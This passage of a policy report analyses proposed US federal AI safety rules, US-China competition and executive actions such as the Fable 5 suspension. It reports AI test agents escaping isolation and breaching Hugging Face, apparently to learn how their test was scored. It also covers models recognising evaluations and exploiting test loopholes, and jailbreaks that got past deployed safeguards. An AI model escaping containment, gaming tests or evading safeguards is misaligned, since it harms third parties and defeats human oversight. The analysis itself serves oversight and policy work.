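Open models are those whose developers have published their weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the frontier, meaning that about four months passed between the first model reaching some level of ability and the first open model matching it. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated that the lag on cyber tasks alone was four to seven months.

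The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models in general trail American ones by about six and a half months. According to the summary in Heffernan (2026), *United States vs China*, the institute used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and calculated that a sixteenfold American advantage in training computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months. It attributes the loss of roughly half that lead to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. This breakdown comes from a model of AI progress, so it is less certain than the lag itself. The institute also campaigns for tighter limits on China's access to chips. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that an Anthropic policy paper gives a similar explanation, adding smuggled chips and rented foreign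 data centres. China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation, and its embassy called claims that Moonshot AI had used it "entirely unfounded".

American and Chinese models look closer on other measures. On Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one, the top American model scored 1,503 in March 2026 and the top Chinese one 1,464. That 39-point gap implies that people would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time. But chat preferences are a poor measure of dangerous abilities. When American and British evaluators tested Kimi K3, an open model that Moonshot released in July, they found it significantly weaker at cyber tasks than the newest American models. Test scores may also overstate a model's abilities if its developer trained it with those tests in mind.

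RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models during 2025, and argued that the real American advantage was total computing power. That prediction looks premature if the lag is still around six months. The argument about computing power has held up better, because a developer that copies or steals a good model still needs chips to run it for millions of users or as thousands of agents.

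Published weights create a problem whatever the developer's nationality. Congress could forbid American companies to publish them, or require cloud services to check who runs them. But it couldn't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a user who has the weights can train away many of the developer's safeguards. A federal rule against misuse might therefore protect people fully only until an open model with the same dangerous ability appears, perhaps four to seven months later. That delay helps if software companies use it to fix vulnerabilities or laboratories use it to improve how they screen DNA orders. Otherwise, the rule mostly postpones the danger, and R in the earlier formula for leverage would then be smaller than the power of the American companies suggests.

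The AI systems most likely to escape their developers' control are the most capable ones, which American companies currently build. A US rule on how those companies test and contain new systems would therefore apply where loss of control is likely to happen first. It would not cover a Chinese laboratory that built equally capable systems six months later with weaker precautions.

### Would binding American developers hand the lead to China?

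The objection is that rules slow American companies while Chinese ones keep going, so the United States bears the burden and ends up with less influence over the technology. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that a lead also makes the country safer. After returning from China in November, he said American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

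People who worry about catastrophe often accept much of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the argument was "absolutely correct". He wanted export controls to create a lead that developers could use to work on safety. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe, though he added that this might not work.

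Using six months of a two-year lead would take up a quarter of it. On the lag estimates, a quarter of the lead is now only about seven weeks if the lead is six and a half months, or one month if it is four. That might be enough time for a round of safety tests, but hardly for a research programme to solve a problem the tests revealed.

Many rules would take much less time than that. A company can publish a safety plan, report incidents and protect whistleblowers while it continues training models, and the California and New York laws mostly require measures like these. The objection is stronger against a licensing scheme or a compulsory waiting period. Both sides weaken their case when they ignore this difference. Critics of regulation sometimes treat every rule as a delay, and advocates sometimes respond by citing the rules that cause the least delay while also asking for the power to block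 releases.

Suppose a rule does delay American developers by two months when they are four months ahead. The simplest sum is

4 − 2 = 2 months.

This assumes that Chinese developers advance at the same speed whatever Americans do. If they learn partly from American models, a delay in the United States also slows them. Call the share of the delay that passes to them f. The remaining lead is then

4 − 2 × (1 − f).

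The four-month lead falls to two months if f is zero and to three if f is one half. If f is one, the lead stays at four months. The estimate that distillation recovers half of the American lead suggests that f is above zero, but isn't enough to determine its value. The delay may also recur with each new generation of models. If each generation took two months longer and f were zero, the lead would be gone after two generations.

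This calculation assumes that a later release means slower development, which is often wrong. A company that must wait two months for test results can start training its next model in the meantime, so its technical lead may hardly change. The four-month figure is also for open models in general. The estimate for Chinese models is six and a half months, and the same delay would leave four and a half. A single theft of model weights could also eliminate the lead, so a rule that made developers improve their security might preserve more of the lead than it used up.

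The largest omission is how much losing a month would matter. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes a dispute over AI systems that build their own successors without human help. Some people expect the first country with such systems to gain a decisive advantage, while others expect the effects to arrive gradually. If the effects are gradual, losing two months is acceptable in exchange for better safety. If they are sudden, two months might decide which country builds such systems first, but an unsafe system would also do the most damage in that case.

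Another reply to the objection is that China will not restrain its developers while the United States refuses to restrain its own. This is plausible for a formal agreement, because neither government has much reason to accept limits alone, but it doesn't show that China would do the same if the United States moved first. By contrast, Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and other supporters of strict chip controls as believing that the United States can safely slow its own development only if it slows China's at the same time.

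These two approaches may conflict, since tighter controls could make Beijing less willing to cooperate. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the November 16 rule, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* said Beijing was prepared to respond to further restrictions with its own. But Trump and President Xi Jinping still discussed AI safety when they met three days after the rule came out. One meeting is weak evidence, but it suggests that a new control need not end talks.

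### What the two governments have agreed

The US and China resumed official talks on AI in May 2026, their first since 2024, according to IANS, an Indian news agency. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which match closely except that the White House used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and Beijing used "AI". Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

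On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. This would be modest cooperation that doesn't require either side to trust the other with its models. It would also give Washington a practical reason to strengthen CAISI, since a country that does little testing has few methods to share.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The scope is unclear because he spoke first of "any military decisions" and later only of major military operations. He described no way for either country to check the other's compliance. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US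 relations* (2026), is more general. It says Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails", but the phrase deserves little weight without confirmation from either government.

None of these commitments limits what American or Chinese companies may train or release. An agreement on military decisions could lower the risk of accidental war, and an incident channel could help if a system escaped its developer's control and spread across borders. It is unclear whether the dialogue's promised November session took place separately from the presidents' meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their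 trade truce.

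## How would federal rules lower the risk?

A federal rule lowers the risk only if it leads somebody to fix a dangerous model, guard it better, keep it off the market or switch it off. That usually takes several steps, and the rule fails if any step fails. Suppose a safety test has a 70% chance of revealing that a model is dangerous, the result has a 70% chance of reaching someone with the power to act, and that person has a 70% chance of acting in time. The rule then prevents the harm only about 34% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why the risk a policy would remove (R in the leverage formula) can be much smaller than the danger.

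Several proposals from 2026 combine these mechanisms. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), covers safety plans, audits, incident reports and emergency orders. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, from Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R), concerns the ability to shut AI systems down. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. The draft would give developers a legal duty to guard against catastrophe and let the government block some releases.

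Both House bills date from July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a record of the FRONTIER Act's progress, lists the bill's introduction and referral to committee on that day, and Rep. Jay Obernolte's office announced it the same day. The bill's text is stamped July 22, and *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, puts its introduction on Tuesday, July 21.

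### Testing and audits

Testing before release can prevent harm if a developer measures whether a model has a dangerous ability, compares the result with a limit it set beforehand, and fixes or withholds the model if it exceeds that limit. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish safety plans that set such limits and explain how test results affect their decisions. The plans would cover internal use of models as well as their release. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment, and developers would need plans in place within a year.

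The company would still interpret the results and decide what to do, and no official would have to approve a release. The mechanism is most likely to fail here, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model, with competitors only months behind, has a strong reason to treat an ambiguous result as acceptable.

Government approval would take the decision to release a model away from the company. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes an earlier proposal under which the Department of Energy would handle approvals and have 360 days to recommend a permanent oversight system. But approval works only if officials understand the tests as well as the developers do, and it delays safe models along with dangerous ones. In September, Senate negotiators were still arguing about who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers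 to work with government experts.

The FRONTIER Act also sets an unusual safety standard, treating safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is a sensible way to weigh the trade-off but hard to use as a legal test, because nobody has a reliable method for estimating the probability that a new model will escape control. A company could also justify a large risk by forecasting even larger benefits. But the bill defines catastrophe broadly, as any single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, if it involves weapons assistance, an autonomous crime or cyberattack, or a model evading control. Officials could therefore act on disasters far smaller than those that worry prioritisers most.

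An audit adds an outsider who can see what the public can't. If the auditor finds that a company's precautions are poor, the company may correct them to avoid a penalty or bad publicity. The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of audit, for companies of different sizes:

- A *large* developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It would hire an auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety plan.
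- A *very large* developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. It would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier to judge whether the plan and safeguards were good enough.

The second audit is much more valuable, because a company can follow a weak plan perfectly. The verifier would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether it was adequate. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

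The FRONTIER Act is less clear about what happens when the verifier finds a serious problem that isn't imminent. It sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to respond or misleading officials, but no specific penalty for leaving the problem unfixed. The Under Secretary might address this in the rules the bill requires her to write on when corrective action is mandatory. Without such a rule, a company could receive a bad report, publish a redacted copy and continue without fixing the problem.

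The verifier's independence is another weak point, because the verifier works for the company it judges. The bill counters this with rules on conflicts of interest, and a verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. However, the bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This protection may be necessary to persuade firms to enter a new market, but it removes one reason for them to be careful.

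In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser, policy director at AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far, though she also wanted further improvements. The licensed audits would start slowly. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, applicants then need approval, and developers have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. If each stage took its full time, the first audit would come more than 18 months after enactment.

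### Incident reports and whistleblowers

When one company's model behaves dangerously, a prompt report can help the government and other companies prevent a worse incident. The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical incidents include stolen weights, loss of control and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Large developers would also have to summarise the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

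The reporting period would start only once a developer had enough facts to believe that an incident had occurred, so a company with poor monitoring might report late without breaking the law. Reports also prevent harm only if someone uses them. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report and send Congress anonymised annual summaries from 2028, but would have no specific duty to warn other developers. A warning that arrives a year later is of little use to developers who are running similar tests now.

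Companies may also hide incidents or play them down. Employees can expose this, and they are more likely to do so if they can keep their jobs. A Senate bill would protect them, according to Congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). Workers who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department, and sue in federal court if it didn't act. They could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. Obernolte has introduced a House version, which no committee had marked up as of November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast.

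The FRONTIER Act would let anyone, including employees, report an incident confidentially, but it lacks whistleblower protections. Its sponsors had included a section on whistleblowers in their June draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the newer bill, calls that section the draft's best-designed provision and recommends restoring it. Doing so seems an easy way to improve the bill. But the law can only compensate people after retaliation. When just a few people know about a problem, the company may easily guess who reported it, and someone who fears a long legal fight may stay silent.

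### Security for model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Good security keeps the model on machines the developer controls, so the developer can still block dangerous requests or shut the model down. The other mechanisms in this section depend on that security. For example, ordering an American company to shut down a model would not stop a stolen copy from running in another country.

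The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to explain how they protect unpublished weights, and all frontier developers to report a theft. But its text doesn't specify how strong the protection must be. A plan might stop ordinary criminals but fail against a foreign intelligence service or a dishonest employee. How much the rule reduced risk would depend on the minimum standard the Under Secretary set. A high standard would be expensive and would slow down researchers by limiting how many of them could work directly with the weights.

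The intruder could also be the model itself. Under the Kill Switch Act, a system gaining unauthorised access to its own weights outside a test would count as a loss of control. Security can reduce this risk too, but only if the developer designs it to stop a skilled attacker who is already inside the network. Security standards can't protect weights that a company chooses to publish.

### Liability

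If a company expects to pay for the harm its models do, it has a financial reason to prevent that harm. Its own engineers can then look for the cheapest precautions, without waiting for an agency to write detailed rules. The trouble is that a company can't pay more than it has. It gains from a precaution if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × the smaller of the damage and what the company could pay.

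Liability works better for moderate disasters than for the very worst ones. A company that could pay at most $1 trillion might cause a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage. A precaution that lowers the chance of that catastrophe by one in 10,000 would be worth $1 billion to society but only $100 million to the company. If the precaution costs $500 million, the company has no financial reason to take it. Compulsory insurance would help somewhat, but insurers have limited funds too. Victims would also have to show which model caused the harm, which might be hard after a cyberattack or an epidemic.

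Stan reports that the duty of care in the Senate draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. This could give courts a clearer standard, but the text had not been published by mid-September, so it was unclear who could sue or what they could recover. The FRONTIER Act has no comparable duty towards victims, but it leaves generally applicable state laws in place, which should include ordinary negligence law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has since called for AI liability rules, incident reports and a power to halt dangerous models.

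### Emergency orders and bans

An emergency power works if officials learn of a danger, decide to act, and give an order that the company is technically able to carry out. Carrying out the order can be hard because a model may be running in many data centres at once, and hospitals or power companies may depend on it.

The AI Kill Switch Act mainly addresses this step. Within 90 days of enactment, the Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring companies to keep the ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. The department would have to consider both milder measures, such as slowing the system or moving users to an earlier version, and the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. If the department ordered a company to act, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which could help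 investigators find out what went wrong.

Homeland Security could give such an order only after deciding that a covered incident had occurred, but the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act on a risk before any harm occurred. The Secretary's order could stop a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could take effect without warning if there were no time to give one. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Except in a constitutional case, courts could not suspend a provisional order before a final order was issued. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

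One person, the Secretary, would have to use these strong powers, and might have to shut down a product with millions of users on uncertain evidence while the company insisted it was safe. The bill would also stop any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would protect companies from improvised orders, but leave no federal alternative if the Secretary refused to act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had recently used export controls to block access to new Anthropic models temporarily. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit such a step if the reason for it were an imminent catastrophe.

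A ban or pause on building AI above some level of ability would mean that nobody has to contain such a system or make decisions about it in the middle of an emergency. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act takes this approach to AI that would far exceed human abilities. The value of a pause depends on what people do with the time.

The limit is hard to define. A ban on superintelligence would prohibit certain abilities, but developers may not know whether a model has them until they have trained it. A limit on computing power is easier to check in advance, but it becomes too loose as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computing power. The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem because it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build an equally dangerous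 model with half the computing power, the law might not cover it.

An American ban would leave Chinese developers, who are only months behind, free to continue. The case for an indefinite ban therefore depends far more on international agreement than the case for incident reports or better security does.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who is covered | What triggers a halt | Who may order it | Highest penalty | State law |
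|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced on July 23 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger companies | An imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | $10 million per violation per day for defying an order; up to 10 years in prison if wilful | Blocks new state duties on developers in three areas |
| AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced on July 23 | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system they offer to others, if its development used over $100 million of computing power | An incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | $20 million a day for defying an order | No clause displacing it |
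| Senate draft, as reported in September | Developers of the most advanced models | A judgement that a model is unsafe to release | The federal government; agency not reported | Not reported | Overrides state AI laws |

The three areas in the first row are disclosure about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the relevant state laws as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. State attorneys general could still ask to receive reports under the federal law and could sue companies that broke it.

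Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On November 19 she released an outline under which stricter state laws would remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and introduce disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These requirements could matter a great deal, since much of that work would happen inside companies before any release. But Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November, and Obernolte had not endorsed the changes.

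### Would the bills have covered the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks got out of their isolated environment and broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, the open-source AI platform. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack, which took place between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents had probably caused it, and announced this the next day. METR, a group that measures AI abilities, investigated afterwards and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

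Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would almost certainly have been in the top tier of developers, and it would probably have had to report the incident. The bill lists "loss of control" as a critical safety incident and makes no exception for tests, though it does make one for deception that a test was designed to provoke. OpenAI could have disputed this because the bill doesn't define loss of control, but agents attacking another company is a very clear example. If OpenAI first had enough evidence on July 20, its report would have been due by July 23.

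OpenAI announced the incident publicly two days before that deadline, so the duty to report would not have sped up this disclosure, although it would have required a less willing company to make one. The bill's safety plans and audits might have helped more, since they cover risks inside the company. A verifier who examined how OpenAI isolated its agents could have found the weakness before the test.

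The Secretary of Commerce could perhaps have ordered a halt, but only if he decided that the models posed a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The breach had no reported effects on that scale, but he might have argued that agents which had attacked one company on their own could do worse if testing continued. The attack had been over for a week when OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so an order could only have prevented a further breach.

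The breach is very unlikely to have shaped the wording of the **AI Kill Switch Act**, because the bill's text is stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI's announcement. It may have affected when the bill was introduced or how much attention it received. News coverage presented the bill as a response to the breach. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, reproduces an article that says Lieu and Moran introduced it in light of OpenAI's admission.

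It is unclear whether the bill would have covered this incident. A covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.) OpenAI could have argued that it owed no report because the whole episode was part of a structured test. Homeland Security could have replied that the test ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in such an environment, which supports the department, but it doesn't define "other structured testing", which helps OpenAI. If the department had won, OpenAI would have had to report within 15 days, by August 4. Without a covered incident, the department could not have required a report or ordered a halt.

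The bill may also miss unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. The bill's text is less clear than this suggests. A company is covered if it sells access to a large AI system, but whether a system is covered depends only on the cost of the computing power used to develop it. OpenAI might have been covered because of its existing products, and then had to report on the unreleased model as well.

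Homeland Security could fix this second problem, because the bill tells it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule. The department has no similar power over the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to fix the testing exclusion. Some exclusion is reasonable, because researchers provoke bad behaviour to study it and might do so less if they had to report every case to the government. A better version would exclude only behaviour that stayed inside the test environment.

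The reported power in the Senate draft applies to the release of unsafe models, so it might not have covered a model that OpenAI was still testing internally. The draft's duty of care could have applied if its final wording covered development as well as finished products. The September report describes no duty to report incidents.

The breach also shows a drawback of relying on tests. OpenAI was measuring a dangerous ability, as most of these proposals would have it do, and the test itself caused the harm. Requiring more tests without better containment could make such accidents more common.

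### What tests and audits can't establish

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but it is much harder to show that the model lacks one. Evaluators may ask the wrong questions or give the model poor tools, and someone else may later get a better result from the same weights. The number of trials is also a limit. If evaluators run n independent trials and see no dangerous behaviour, they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about

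3 ÷ n.

If a model gives no dangerous responses in 10,000 trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of dangerous responses is about 0.03%. At a rate just below that limit, a billion uses would produce nearly 300,000 dangerous responses. Ten thousand clean results therefore provide very little reassurance when a single failure could be catastrophic.

Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does elsewhere. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This ability would give a model a fairly good idea of when to hide something, though the result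 doesn't prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro would behave differently when it recognised a test. Newer models may be better at recognising tests. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in them.

Audits have a similar problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would work even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. An annual review of whether a company followed its safety plan is much closer to the lowest level. Better access would bring auditors closer to the highest, but no one yet knows which measurements prove that a highly capable system is safe.

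The FRONTIER Act partly assumes that someone knows how to verify that a model is safe. Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary would have to find that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure acceptable protection against catastrophe in the models it assessed. An official who took this literally might have to refuse every applicant. Companies would have to hire a verifier only after the first licence was issued, so in that case the bill's most demanding audits might never start. More likely, the Under Secretary would license verifiers that used the best methods available and revise the rules as research improved. That would be worth doing, but a good report from a verifier would then mean that a company had followed the best current practice, which might still be far from safe.

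## What has executive action achieved, and how long has it lasted?

While those bills wait in Congress, presidents and agencies have acted under existing law. To judge the results, it helps to ask whether AI developers did something they would not otherwise have done, and whether the change lasted. The first question relates to R in the leverage formula, and the second to T.

### A reporting duty that lasted under fifteen months

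President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It instructed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which might help someone design a pathogen. Companies had to disclose their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and how the model performed in red-team tests.

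The legal basis for the reporting requirement was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government direct industry and collect information about companies important to national defence. The Act made the requirement binding without a new statute, but companies only had to report, so they could still release a model immediately after reporting an alarming test result.

The White House said in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to use this power on the leading developers. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. It is hard to tell how much difference the duty made, because the reports were confidential. By outside estimates, training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Biden signed the order, took about a fifth of the computation that would have triggered reporting,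 so in its first year the duty probably applied mainly to plans for future models.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and 448 days after Biden signed it. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* interprets the revocation as a sign that Trump wanted lighter regulation. The duty could still have a lasting effect if it became the basis for something more durable.

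Some effects of executive action have lasted. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act all use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations set by executive order. The government's AI testing institute also survived.

### The testing centre that outlived the order

The Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute within days of Biden's order and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it on national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

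Companies have always taken part in the institute's tests voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026 (AI Law Wiki, 2026). This voluntary arrangement has outlasted the binding duty and expanded under a president who opposes AI regulation, probably because it places little burden on companies and because both administrations wanted to know what the models could do. The institute has also been cheap. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in fiscal year 2024, about an eighth of the $84 million a year that Watney thinks a fully capable CAISI would need.

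The evaluations have found weaknesses. In late 2024, American and British evaluators tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and usually got past its safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, techniques for making a model ignore its restrictions. Anthropic had already released the model when the evaluators published this result, and it kept selling it afterward.

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI's staff had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

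In that case, federal evaluators found flaws that OpenAI's own staff had missed, and the company clearly fixed them sooner than it otherwise would have. But OpenAI had already launched the product, and any software company would want to fix such flaws. There seems to be no public case before June 2026 in which a CAISI evaluation stopped or delayed a release.

### The order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The announcement alarmed officials, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The administration, which had issued an order against state AI laws four months earlier, then drafted an order on testing models before release. The draft gave the government up to 90 days to review each model. In May, the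 White House called off the signing because Trump feared the order would weaken American companies' lead. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry figures and Trump advisers, including the technology investor David Sacks, had lobbied against the draft.

Trump signed a weaker version, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*), on June 2. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and may help choose those partners. The review therefore comes before the release to partners, though news reports often describe it as coming before public release.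 Because 30 days is a maximum, a much shorter review would also comply.

This process covers models only on the basis of their cyber ability. It would not cover a model that was average at hacking, even if the model could help a novice make a pathogen or was good at deceiving its developer. Sacks wrote that the order should apply only to models with a significant jump in cyber ability, such as Mythos, and not to routine updates.

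The order also states that its testing section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it builds significant machinery for reviewing models. A later section of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers against a model already on sale.

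### Why Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others worked with the company for thousands of hours in total before the launch to attack Fable 5's safeguards, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour.

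Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on June 12 requiring it to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

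The letter was an "is-informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell an individual company that it needs a licence for certain exports. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended it before a House committee in July. He said the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He also said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, but would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that assessing models was CAISI's job.

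According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5, and all eight other models that the company tested could write the same demonstration. One of the eight came from Moonshot, a Chinese developer the letter did not affect. If this is correct, withdrawing Fable 5 did almost nothing to hinder attackers. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the government does not appear to have published an analysis that contradicts it.

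Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Commerce let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). This sounds very much like an approval process, although the June order had said it was not creating one.

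No other executive action has changed a frontier developer's conduct so visibly. Anthropic withdrew its newest models worldwide and altered the safeguards before Fable 5 came back. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it started drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four criteria:

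- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

Anthropic says the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale could help officials decide when to intervene, and may prove more valuable than the suspension.

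The suspension also deprived defenders of Mythos 5 for two weeks, and critics said it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up.

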